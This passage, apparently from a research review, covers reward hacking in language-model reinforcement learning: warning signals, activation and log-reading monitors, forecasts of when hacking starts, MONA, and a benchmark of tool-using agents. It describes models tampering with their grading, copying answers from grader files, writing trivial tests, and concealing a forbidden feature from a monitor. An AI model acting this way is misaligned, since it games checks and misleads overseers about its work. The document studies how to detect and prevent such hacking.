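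These results make Δ more useful as a stopping signal than as an early warning. It peaks at about the same time as the panel's score, and developers can recognize a peak only after the curve falls. With readings every 25 steps, a developer who waits for three lower readings after a peak at step 250 would stop at step 325. The delay uses extra computing time but does little harm if the checkpoint from step 250 is still available.

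Mahmoud and colleagues checked two other explanations for a rise in Δ:

- The answers written with the rubric might have deteriorated until they resembled the ordinary ones. In the runs with the weak verifier, the panel's average score for them stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, always well above the score for ordinary answers.
- Longer answers might have raised Δ automatically. In medicine, answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak verifier and 2.8 times as long with the strong one, yet Δ stalled with the weak verifier and kept rising with the strong one.

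Because Δ compares the policy with answers written to satisfy the rubric, it can't detect what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong verifier, Δ rose until the end of training and so gave no warning, even though the same three judges preferred the original model's answers when they graded without the rubric.

The policies wrote single answers without tools, so the study did not test the signal on multi-step agents.

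### An agent that reads the training log

Wang, Hao and colleagues tested whether a language model agent could find hacking from the training log alone, without the access to the policy or the reward model that the other signals require. They used their CHERRL runs, for which they had already dated the onset of hacking. They gave the agent the training step, prompt, output, proxy score and rubric for each rollout, but not the clean score or the planted bias.

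The agent can read rollouts, calculate statistics, run its own Python code and keep notes on its hypotheses. In successful cases, it compared early and late outputs, guessed which feature the policy had learned to exploit, measured how common that feature was at several training steps, and then looked more closely at the steps where the feature began to spread.

Two alternatives used the same underlying model, Qwen3.5-plus. One was Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on that model instead of its usual one. The other was a simple monitor that read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps, three examples at a time, without comparing steps. The table shows how many steps each estimate was from the reference onset.

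| Setting | Log-reading agent | General coding agent | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, warm phrases | 7 late | 23 late | No alert |
| HealthBench, particular words | 5 early | 5 late | No alert |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 16 late | 104 late | 53 late |
| VerInstruct, layout | 82 late | 40 late | 18 early |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 6 early | 14 late | No alert |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 4 late | 12 late | 146 early |

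The log-reading agent was off by 20 steps on average and the general agent by 33. Most of the log-reading agent's total error came from the layout, which spread so gradually that the agent's estimate still fell within the range of reference dates. The simple monitor missed three of the six runs, and giving it the proxy score didn't help. The standard deviation of its estimates across repeated trials was roughly 160 steps, compared with about 8 for the log-reading agent.

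The agent detected hacking in all six runs, a recall of 100%. Because the policy hacked in every run, the test can't measure the agent's precision. Including the two CHERRL runs without hacking would have given a first indication of how often the agent raises false alarms.

The test also doesn't establish any lead time, because the agent worked from the complete log after training had finished. It could trace the feature backwards from the final outputs, where the hack was obvious. During a live run, those outputs would not exist yet. When the researchers limited tool calls, the agent often placed the onset near the end of the log, which suggests that it needs many comparisons to recognize a feature that is still spreading. In an exploratory trial, a version with a different model compared little more than the first and last checkpoints and dated the onset to step 631 instead of 116.

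The agent sometimes dated a problem correctly but misdiagnosed it. A second version, which used Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, dated the self-praise on HealthBench to within one step but described it as a formatting template. Developers who acted on that description would have repaired the wrong part of the verifier. Still, at about five cents per run, the agent is cheap enough to use for a first reading of the log before a person investigates.

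The CHERRL tasks had single answers, so this detector hasn't been tested on multi-step agents either. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) propose a different approach in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. According to Wang, Hao and colleagues, the paper covers DPO and reinforcement learning without language models, so it is unclear how well the approach would work on language model agents.

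### Watching activations while the model writes

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tried to detect reward hacking before the model finishes its answer in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families. For each model, they trained adapters (small sets of additional weights) on data with shares of reward-hacking examples ranging from 0% to 100%.

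The monitor records the activations in the last four layers at every token. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses them as a few active features, from which a simple classifier estimates the probability of hacking at that token. The monitor averages these probabilities over the reasoning, or over the answer if there is no reasoning, and flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5.

The researchers trained the monitor only on the adapters with 0% and 100% hacking examples and tested it on the mixtures in between. They used GPT-4o's judgements of the answers as the correct labels. For direct answers from the mixed adapters, F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, ranged from 0.76 (Llama with 5% hacking examples) to 0.95.

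An F1 score depends on how common hacks are in the test set. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the alarm in the base-rate example has an F1 of 0.86 if half of the rollouts are hacks, but 0.38 if 2% are. Developers therefore can't infer from high scores on adapters trained to hack how well the monitor would perform when hacking has just begun and hacks are still rare.

The monitor may also be detecting which data the model was trained on rather than whether a particular answer is a hack, because its classifier learned to distinguish one adapter's activations from another's. Its average probability rose with the share of hacking examples, which fits both explanations. Its agreement with GPT-4o's labels is better evidence that it detects hacks, but those labels can be wrong.

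The warning here comes within a single answer. In Llama, the signal was strongest early in the reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it grew towards the end. An early signal could let developers interrupt an answer before the user sees it. The study doesn't show how many training steps remain before gold reward falls, because it compared finished adapters instead of following a run across checkpoints. It also didn't include multi-step agents.

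Rewarding a policy for not triggering a monitor can make that monitor less reliable, and may also degrade monitors that were not used in training. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports preliminary experiments in which training against a language model monitor sometimes degraded a separate deception probe.

### What long rollouts would change

On long tasks, a hack may occupy only a small part of the rollout, so averaging an activation monitor's scores over the whole rollout can hide it. Suppose an agent writes 20,000 tokens and the hack takes up 200 of them. If the monitor gives those tokens a hacking probability of 0.9 and all the others 0.1, the average is 0.108, far below a threshold of 0.5.

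The self-internalization gap would also be harder to measure on long tasks. It needs 3,000 sampled answers per checkpoint, which is practical for short medical answers. If each sample were a two-hour coding task, one reading would take 6,000 hours of agent time, so developers would have to use far fewer tasks and accept a noisier curve. The measurement also needs a rubric in the prompt, which tasks graded only by tests don't have. The PRIME questions would be harder to answer because the policy would have to assess a large program, perhaps along with the record of how it was built, instead of one short solution.

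Developers could avoid the averaging problem by dividing each rollout into sections and raising an alarm if any section looks suspicious, but this creates more opportunities for false alarms. If a 20,000-token rollout has 100 sections and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest sections, it will flag about 63% of honest rollouts, assuming its errors are independent. To keep that figure at 5%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one honest section in 2,000.

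## Can the onset be predicted before training starts?

Developers can calculate an early-warning metric only after training has begun, when they have already paid for part of the run. A forecast made before training would let them compare training plans and run only the safest. To make that forecast, they need to know how a hack that the starting policy almost never produces becomes common.

### How training finds and reinforces a rare hack

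Suppose the starting policy hacks in one rollout in 1,000, and each training step samples 2,048 rollouts. If the rollouts are independent, the chance that a step contains at least one hack is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁴⁸ ≈ 0.87.

With 256 rollouts per step, the chance of sampling a hack in any one step is about 23%, so a run of a few hundred steps will almost certainly sample at least one.

A sampled hack affects the policy only if its reward differs from others in its group. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) gives the advantage of a passing rollout under GRPO with pass/fail rewards as √((G − k)/k), where k is the number of passing rollouts in a group of G. In a group of eight, a hack that is the only pass has an advantage of √7, or about 2.6. If five honest solutions also pass, the hack's advantage drops to about 0.6.

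If all eight rollouts for a prompt pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls these zero-variance prompts, and *DAPO* (2025) replaces them with prompts that have mixed results. Training therefore reinforces hacks most on tasks where honest attempts usually fail.

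*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, for an idealized version of GRPO, any policy that training converges to has a higher probability of success than the starting policy. "Success" here means any output the verifier accepts, including hacks.

The first few updates are noisy, because a single successful rollout contains much besides the hack. Once hacks are common, they can quickly replace correct answers. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), hacks already made up 56% of accepted answers at the start. After GRPO had sampled 320 responses, the acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4% and correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

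### Does the initial hack rate determine the onset?

The simplest forecast is that hacking takes over sooner in policies that hack more often before training. Jessica Li tested this in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), published by Prime Intellect, a company that hosts reinforcement learning runs. She trained Llama 3.2 1B to write stories about an ancient forest and, without telling the model, rewarded it for using a particular word.

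| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

"Tuesday" appeared in 47.7% of stories by step 100, when its run ended. Li concludes that rarity delays a hack but doesn't prevent it, and that above a frequency of about 1%, each doubling of frequency brings the hack forward by three to five steps.

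The general trend is clear, but the three lowest percentages match one, two and three appearances in 640 stories, which would be too few to rank those words reliably. "Tuesday" also fits badly in a forest story, and the model wrote a different kind of story to include it. The poor fit may have slowed the hack as much as the word's rarity did.

Li's other runs show that frequency isn't the only influence on the onset. She rewarded the word "silver" in tasks with several explicit writing rules. When the model earned the ordinary reward only by following every rule, which it almost never managed, "silver" reached half of the responses in 38 steps. The ordinary reward stayed near zero in that setup, so the hidden word accounted for almost all the difference in reward between rollouts. When each of seven rules counted separately and the model could improve gradually, "silver" took 77 steps to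 reach half of the responses.

*SimHack* reports further limits to the simple forecast. A starting policy that hacked more before training sometimes took much longer to reach the onset than one that hacked less. The same starting policy also reached it at very different times when the researchers changed the order of the prompts, the number of rollouts per prompt or the learning rate. These results are consistent with Li's table, which compares hacks under a single training recipe. The initial rate helps predict the onset when everything else stays the same, but developers choosing between recipes or models can't rely on it alone.

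Chance also affects the outcome. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a study in which the policy found a flaw in its verifier and training collapsed in only five of ten repeated runs.

A low initial rate is also hard to measure. If developers find no hacks in 3,000 rollouts, the true rate could still be about 0.1% (the 95% upper bound), which is the rate in the example above. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* tries to estimate such rates with fewer samples. The researchers start the model's answer with reasoning that tends to lead to an exploit, then correct for how unlikely the model was to produce that reasoning on its own. But early in training, this method underestimates the exploit rate by orders of magnitude.

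### Simulating a run before paying for it

The SimHack researchers built a simulator that accounts for the whole training recipe. Their data come from 325 GRPO runs of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems, covering 33 recipes and about 9,000 GPU-hours. In 305 runs, the model could interfere with its own grading, and in the other 20 it could earn full reward by passing only the example tests in the prompt. A successful hack earned the same reward as a correct solution.

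Automatic detectors label each rollout as correct, hacking or other. In the larger set, "hacking" includes failed attempts and correct solutions that also tamper with the grading, so the hack rate covers more than the rollouts that pass the proxy and fail the gold measure. The onset is again the step at which the hack rate first reaches one half.

The simulator contains no language model. It stores three probabilities for each training prompt, one for each label, and works as follows:

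1. Sample rollouts from the real starting policy to estimate the initial probabilities for every prompt.
2. Take the next prompts in the order the recipe specifies, and draw the planned number of imaginary rollouts from their current probabilities.
3. Give each imaginary rollout a GRPO-style advantage based on the rewards in its group.
4. Update the probabilities for all prompts, including those not in the batch.
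5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the end of the run, then simulate the whole run again, 100 times in all, to get a distribution of onsets.

The update in step 4 has the form

Sₜ₊₁ ∝ α(Bₜ) ⊙ Sₜ + β(Bₜ).

S is the table of probabilities, B is the batch of sampled outcomes, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The sign ∝ means that each prompt's three probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The α term strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and the β term adds new ones, including hacking that spreads from other prompts. The researchers fit both terms to real reference runs so that the predicted behaviour at each step matches what the model did.

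The simulator updates log-odds instead of probabilities, which helps it reproduce a slow start followed by a rapid rise. Suppose a prompt starts with 1% hacking, 20% correct and 79% other. Adding 2 to the log-odds of hacking against "other" raises the hack rate to only 7%, while adding 5 raises it to 60%.

The β term also identifies the prompts whose hacks most increase hacking on other prompts, which may not be the prompts that fail most often. In the smaller set of runs, faulty code that happened to pass the examples was common at first and hard-coded answers were much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) also finds that the number of flaws is a poor guide to the outcome, since two verifier repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

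### How accurate were the forecasts?

The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They then forecast the onset for the 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes, and checked the forecasts by running each recipe ten times. For comparison, they used five of the ten real runs to predict the other five.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
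|---|---|---|
| Error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Loss for the 20th-percentile onset (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

SimHack's forecasts beat estimates from five real runs of the same recipe partly because onsets vary so much that five runs give a noisy estimate. The test design adds to the difference, because when ten runs are split in half and one half has late onsets, the other half tends to have early ones. Even a forecast that matched the centre of all ten runs would therefore have roughly half the error of the five-run estimate, which is about what SimHack achieved. The forecasts were about as accurate as this test could show, but the result doesn't mean that simulation is better than running a recipe many times.

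Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one recipe, which used a lower learning rate. This is probably because no run reached the onset, in which case the researchers record the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

A cautious developer would care most about the 20th percentile, the step by which a fifth of runs have reached the onset. SimHack predicted that step barely better than five real runs did.

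The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for a single run of the larger model. But the researchers also sampled 1,024 rollouts for each of 992 problems to estimate the initial probabilities. That is about a million rollouts, as many as 17 average training runs produce. The researchers can reuse the estimates for every recipe with the same starting policy, so the method is worthwhile only when there are many recipes to compare.

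### Choosing a safer order for the prompts

The researchers also designed several prompt orders by hand to delay hacking. They simulated these orders, selected four and tested them in real training. With the selected orders, the onset came on average 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders: random, easy problems first, hack-prone problems first and hack-prone problems last. Before the onset, the selected orders produced correct solutions without hacking 4.7% more often, in relative terms.

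The delay is large, but some of it may be due to the choice of baselines. The easy-first order, one of the four baselines, reached the onset earlier than many of the others, so the delay relative to a random order alone may be smaller. The researchers report no real runs of the designs they rejected, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from the simulator and how much from the people who designed the orders.

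Their explanation for the easy-first result fits the GRPO arithmetic. Hard problems come late in that order, and few honest solutions compete with hacks on them. More rollouts per prompt also made the onset earlier. With 16 prompts per step, going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt raises the total from 256 to 1,024 rollouts. The chance that a step includes at least one instance of a hack that occurs in one of every 1,000 rollouts then rises from 23% to 64%.

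### Which loophole will the policy exploit first?

A verifier may have several flaws, and the policy may exploit one long before the others. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict the first one from its "exposure", the number of rewarded hacks expected in the first training step:

exposure = rollouts per step × share of rollouts with the hack × share of those hacks the judge accepts.

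The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with language models as judges. The hacks were 14 kinds of empty answer that some judges mark as correct. Before training, the model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples of the hacks to make them more frequent.

In one run, the policy gave one kind of empty answer 2.13% of the time, and the judge accepted it on 61% of problems. With 256 rollouts per step, its exposure was 3.3. The judge accepted another kind on 90% of problems, but the policy gave it only 0.59% of the time, for an exposure of 1.4. The researchers predicted that the policy would exploit the first kind, starting around step 82, with a 90% range of 44 to 153. It did so at step 60. (They count exploitation from a sustained rise of 5 percentage points, well before half of the rollouts hack.)

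Hacking occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the hack with the highest exposure. Choosing the hack that the judge accepted most often would have been right in six of those runs, and choosing the most frequent hack would have been right in two. The 12 runs share three starting policies, so they are not fully independent. In six further runs with new starting policies, the predictions were also right about which hack the policy would exploit first, and every onset fell within its predicted range.

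Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Fewer honest answers passed on these problems, so a hack that the judge accepted had about 2.6 times the advantage it had on easy ones. But the hard and easy sets came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

In the main runs, no hack with an exposure below 1.92 took off within 300 steps. This threshold does not hold in other environments. In the December 2025 LeetCode testbed, the initial rate of 0.09% gives an exposure of at most 0.23, but the model still learned to hack. Developers can use exposure to rank the flaws within one setup, but they would need reference runs to predict when a hack will take off.

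Fixing the most exposed flaw may not help for long. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the hack that had come first in two of the runs, the policy started using another hack only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

### Seven attempts that produced no lasting hacking

Forecasts also have to allow for flaws that the policy never exploits. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, posted in August 2026, reports seven attempts to use GRPO to make Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct hack a word-guessing game. The model had already learned from examples to play competently. The proxy gave points for the coloured tiles that show correct letters, while the gold score rewarded solving the puzzle in few turns, so a model could gain proxy reward by collecting tiles instead of solving it.

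In the first attempts, tile-collecting earned only about 0.03 to 0.04 points more than normal play, which the author considers too little to shift the policy away from solving. In two of those runs, the solve rate rose from 57.5% to 66.5% and 68.0%. GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group, so a difference of 0.03 matters little if other reward differences between games are much larger.

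The author then added up points over all turns instead of averaging them, which made long games higher-scoring and increased the exploit's advantage to about 1.2 points. In the sixth attempt, games grew to the maximum of six turns midway through training and then shortened again. The seventh attempt removed the KL penalty, but hacking still didn't last. The author attributes the failures to a combination of the model's initial skill, the KL penalty, GRPO's reliance on the model's own games, and the averaging of points in the earlier runs.

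A simpler possible explanation is that the apparent burst of hacking just reflects a few hard words. The sixth attempt lasted about 100 groups of eight games, or 800 rollouts, roughly what SimHack's runs sample in three steps. Each of the reported average game lengths (5.38, 6.00 and 3.75 turns) could be the average of a single group of eight games on one secret word.

The model was capable of the exploit. After fine-tuning on games from a scripted player that collected tiles before trying to solve the puzzle, the model's proxy score rose from 0.390 to 0.527 and its gold score fell from 0.245 to 0.207. The seven attempts suggest that a tiny advantage may not be enough for hacking to emerge, but they don't establish how large the advantage has to be. The study, described as exploratory, used a single random seed.

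### Forecasting hacks in a new environment

SimHack requires developers to know about a loophole and have a detector for it. Otherwise, the simulator will count its use as correct or other behaviour and give no warning. But developers who can detect every hack might prefer to close the loophole or penalize its use. The SimHack researchers reply that loopholes become harder to close as environments grow more complex, and that penalizing detected hacks can teach a policy to hide them. Forecasting is therefore most useful for a flaw that developers know about but can't easily repair.

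The prompts also have to come from the same pool as in the reference runs, because the simulator learns separate parameters for each prompt. A new set of tasks needs new reference runs, and if the small model never finds the loophole, those runs will contain no data on how hacking spreads.

SimHack's forecasts extend from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters within one model family, Qwen3. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models tend not to carry hacking over from one coding problem to another, and found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models do so much more readily after fine-tuning. The cross-prompt effects that SimHack learned from Qwen3 may therefore be weaker than those in other families.

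SimHack and the exposure method have been tested only on single answers of at most 1,536 tokens. The initial measurements would take much more compute on longer tasks, so developers would have to use far fewer rollouts and could easily miss the rare hacks that the forecast depends on.

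## Do the chat patterns hold for agents on long tasks?

The chat experiments suggest five patterns to look for in agents: gold reward peaks and then falls, a formula predicts gold reward from KL distance, the fall comes later with a better proxy, policy size has little effect, and change is gradual. The training runs on medical answers, number puzzles and programming exercises can't show whether these patterns hold on long tasks, because the policy wrote a single answer each time. Long tasks differ in several ways that could change the curves.

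### What changes when a task is long

A learned reward model scores answers on a continuous scale, so a slightly longer or more flattering answer may score slightly higher. The policy can therefore learn to exploit a flaw gradually. A pass/fail check gives no reward for an exploit until it works, and then gives full reward. If the check has several loopholes, the policy may find one at training step 100 and another at step 300, and gold reward would then fall in stages.

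Some hacks also take several steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-step reward hack as one that needs at least two steps, none of which is sufficient alone. If a hack needs three particular steps, and the policy takes each independently with 10% probability, the hack occurs in 0.1% of rollouts. If training raises each probability to 20%, the hack rate becomes 0.8%. At 50% it is 12.5%, and at 80% it is 51%. So when the probability of each step rises steadily, the hack rate stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly.

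This arithmetic assumes that the policy combines the moves by chance, which may no longer be true of the strongest models. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* says that earlier hacks were usually simple or took models a long time to learn, while recent models often reason about how developers evaluate them and plan multi-step hacks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the non-profit research institute MIRI, also notes that exploits now involve more steps and more complex ones. A policy that can plan a hack may produce it at a much higher rate at the start of training than the product of the three probabilities.

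An agent may also have access to the files and tools that produce its score. In the chat runs, the policy could influence the proxy reward only through the text of its answer. If an agent can read or edit part of its verifier, the same work can earn different rewards depending on what else the agent did.

Long rollouts take more compute, so developers can run fewer of them per training step, and a rare hack is less likely to turn up in any one step. But a long rollout also gives the policy more chances to find a loophole. If each action has a one-in-10,000 chance of revealing it, a rollout of 200 actions will do so about 2% of the time. Developers therefore can't predict from task length alone whether hacking will start earlier or later.

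Long rollouts also take longer to grade, so developers have fewer gold scores at each checkpoint and can more easily miss a fall in gold reward.

### Why KL distance is hard to compare

KL distance adds up over the tokens in a rollout. Suppose training has changed two policies by an average of 0.001 nats per token. The KL distance is 0.5 nats for the policy that writes 500-token answers and 50 nats for the one that writes 50,000-token rollouts.

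In the earlier example of the reinforcement learning formula (α = 0.8, β = 0.4), gold reward peaks at a gain of 1.09. The gain is 0.66 at a KL distance of 0.5 nats, before the peak, and 0.12 at 50 nats, after it. By this formula, the policy at 50 nats would have lost nearly all its improvement, although its individual token choices have changed no more than those of the policy at 0.5 nats. Researchers would have to refit α and β for each task length.

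Dividing the KL distance by the number of tokens makes the two policies look alike, but it can hide a hack. Suppose both policies used to tamper with their tests in one rollout in 1,000 and now always do so. That decision adds log(1,000), or about 6.9 nats, whatever the length of the rollout. The KL distance of the short answer rises from 0.5 to 7.4 nats. For the long rollout it rises from 50 to 56.9 nats, but the average per token rises only from 0.00100 to 0.00114, which a developer could easily mistake for ordinary drift.

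Farquhar and colleagues make a related objection to KL penalties, which is that distance from the starting policy isn't directly connected to how dangerous an action is, how surprising the new policy is, or how hard it is to supervise. Developers also can't easily choose the penalty's strength if they can't see the hack it is meant to prevent.

### A learned reward model for household tasks

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) comes closest to repeating the chat experiments with an agent. The agent plays ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. It types one command at a time and has at most 30 actions. The policy and the reward model both started from Llama 3.2 3B.

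The proxy is a process reward model, which scores each action instead of waiting for the end of the rollout. Training went through these stages:

1. The current policy attempted the tasks thousands of times, and the game recorded which attempts succeeded.
2. For each action a in situation s, Choudhury averaged the later rewards of all the rollouts that had taken that action in that situation. This average, Q(s, a), estimates how promising the action is.
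3. The reward model learned to predict Q(s, a).
4. The policy trained on pairs of its own responses, with the reward model choosing the better one of each pair. A KL penalty kept it near the policy from the previous round.

The game's success check provides an exact gold reward. With a reward model trained on 10,000 rollouts, the process reward on validation data kept rising, but after 400 training steps the success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%. This is the same kind of overoptimization as in the chat experiments, in an agent that acts over many turns and is trained by updating its weights.

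The size of the 12-point fall from 82% is uncertain. ALFWorld has two evaluation sets, of 139 and 134 tasks. If the curve comes from either one, the 95% margin for a difference between two independent scores is about ±10 points, only slightly smaller than the fall. In another run with 10,000 rollouts, the success rate dropped from 64% to 32% and then rose again, which Choudhury attributes to noise in the reward model. A fall in the gold curve can therefore be temporary, and further runs would help show whether this one was lasting.

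Choudhury also looked for a warning that didn't require measuring success. Choudhury scored the policy throughout training with several reward models, each trained on a different part of the data, but all their scores kept rising. This doesn't conflict with the result from Coste and colleagues, who prevented overoptimization by training on the lowest score in their ensemble, because Choudhury used an ensemble only for detection. Choudhury's result suggests that reward models trained on rollouts from the same policy can have the same errors on behaviour absent from all their training data.

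Updating the proxy helped. After each round, Choudhury trained a new reward model on new rollouts from the improved policy. The success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1% over three rounds. Within each round it levelled off, which Choudhury attributes to the policy exploiting the reward model outside its training data. Gao and colleagues gave the same explanation for the fall in gold reward in chat models. The new rollouts also contained more successes to learn from, so correcting exploited errors may not account for all of the improvement.

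A further experiment added information from 70,000 rollouts of an older reference policy to the reward. Learning became much steadier, and the success rate kept rising for 700 steps, reaching 82%. The run that dipped to 32% did not use this information. Both results support the third feature, that a better proxy delays or softens the fall.

### Twenty-five nats without a collapse

Choudhury also used the reward model without further training. At each turn, the policy generated 16 candidate responses, and the agent used the one with the highest score. For the policy from the first round, this raised the success rate from 73.9% to 84.3%.

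The formula for best-of-n sampling gives a KL distance of about 1.8 nats for the best of 16. The agent took 13.5 actions on average, so its whole rollout could be as far as 25 nats from the original policy. Reaching that distance with a single chat answer would require choosing the best of more than 100 billion answers, and Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000.

The agent could move this far and still improve because its total KL distance came from mild selection at each of many turns. In a chat model, all 25 nats would come from extremely strong selection on a single answer. A KL limit taken from chat experiments could therefore stop an agent's training long before its gold reward peaks.

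Stronger selection can still make an agent worse. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, tested several reward models by beam search, which extends a number of partial rollouts at once and keeps those with the highest scores. (Choudhury's method is also called AgentPRM, but the two differ.) One task was WebShop, a simulated online shop with 100 test queries. The agent was Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the table shows its success rate as the search grew:

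| Reward model | Keep 2, expand 2 | Keep 4, expand 4 | Keep 8, expand 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 19.5% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| Process value model | 30.0% | 50.0% | 57.5% |
| AgentPRM | 30.5% | 51.5% | 62.5% |

The outcome reward model learned to predict whether a complete rollout succeeds. More search against it lowered the success rate by 11.5 points, which is slightly more than chance would easily explain with 100 queries. Xi and colleagues suggest that false positives or reward hacking may cause such declines. The model may also have failed because beam search used it to score partial rollouts. On BabyAI, a grid game, more search against the same kind of reward model raised the agent's score from 73.8 to 78.8.

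Xi and colleagues ran a short test of PPO training on BabyAI and TextCraft, a crafting game. Policies trained with AgentPRM improved faster or more stably than those trained with the other reward models. This again fits the third feature, although the beam search results come from selection alone, with no change to the policy's weights.

### Rewards that reach back to earlier steps

In Choudhury's experiment, the proxy failed because it was a learned model with errors. In a paper named after the training method Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied hacks in which an early action makes a later reward easier to earn. Their comparison isolates one cause of hacking.

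In a two-step task, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the first action to maximize r₁ + r₂, the rewards from both steps. MONA trains it to maximize only r₁, which includes an overseer's opinion of whether the action looks useful for the next step. Both methods receive the same rewards, so if ordinary training produces a hack and MONA doesn't, the likely cause is that the later reward reinforced the earlier action.

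The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step programming problems. The model first wrote ten tests for each problem, and a language model scored whether they were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The model then wrote a program, and its reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed. Separate high-quality tests supplied the gold reward. The researchers trained ten policies with each method.

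With ordinary training, the policies learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. These policies earned a high observed reward, but their programs did badly on the separate tests. The MONA policies earned less observed reward but did better on the separate tests, so a developer who compared only training rewards would have picked the worse method.

The experiment gives strong evidence of a gap between proxy and gold reward, but weaker evidence that gold reward peaks and then falls. To leave room for improvement, Farquhar and colleagues told the model in its prompt that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution. Gold reward therefore started artificially low, and they say the prompt probably affected exploration in subtle ways.

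Their second environment used a different kind of gold measure. A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten text. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Normally trained policies almost never triggered the monitor, yet they scored higher than a policy that ignored nationality could have.

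To find out why, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The normally trained policies' reward fell sharply, which shows that nationality was affecting their decisions, while the MONA policies' reward hardly changed. This kind of test could also help with long rollouts, since it shows what a decision depends on without anyone needing to find the relevant passage in the text.

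The normally trained policies first learned a hack that needed little coordination between the two steps, and later found a better one that relied on it. Gaps measured early and late in training can therefore come from different hacks, even if the curve between them looks smooth.

Both tasks had only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues tested longer sequences in a small grid game without a language model. The agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects this. An agent that blocks the camera can score twice. The researchers varied how many moves ahead the agent considered when choosing an action. If it looked too few moves ahead, it failed the task. With a somewhat longer horizon, it pushed in one box as intended, and with an even longer one, it blocked the camera and pushed in both.

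Long tasks may therefore allow hacks that short ones don't. An algorithm such as GRPO gives every action in a rollout credit for the final result, so its horizon is the whole rollout. Scoring each step separately doesn't necessarily change this. When Farquhar and colleagues based the overseer's approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model finished the task, hacking returned in the loan environment. Choudhury's process rewards come from the outcomes of completed rollouts, so they can also credit earlier actions for later rewards.

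MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming environment, for example, a model could still write a program that only reproduces the expected outputs of its tests.

### Does reinforcement learning make tool-using agents hack more?

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 finished models from 2024 and 2025. The models used a command line and Python to do jobs such as cleaning data, investigating server logs and speeding up programs. The benchmark recorded every command and every file that an agent read or changed. Software outside the agent's environment checked the results on hidden data.

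Thaman counts a run as an exploit if the agent takes a forbidden shortcut, such as copying an answer from the grader's files or inventing an intermediate result. Such a run may still produce the correct output, so the exploit rate may include runs that are not hacks.

Each task also had a harder version, with more data or tighter limits but the same opportunities to cheat. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones. Here are five of the 13 models:

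| Model | Success, standard tasks | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The most informative comparison is between two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero, which share an architecture and initial training on text. V3 then learned mainly from worked examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero exploited the tasks about 23 times as often. Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association but not a clean test of reinforcement learning, because everything after the initial training differed between the two models.

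Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 had an exploit rate of zero on the standard tasks and the highest success rate of any model. Thaman classes it among models trained with reinforcement learning as one part of a broader programme that included safety training. How often a model exploits may depend more on what its training rewards and what else the training includes than on whether it uses reinforcement learning.

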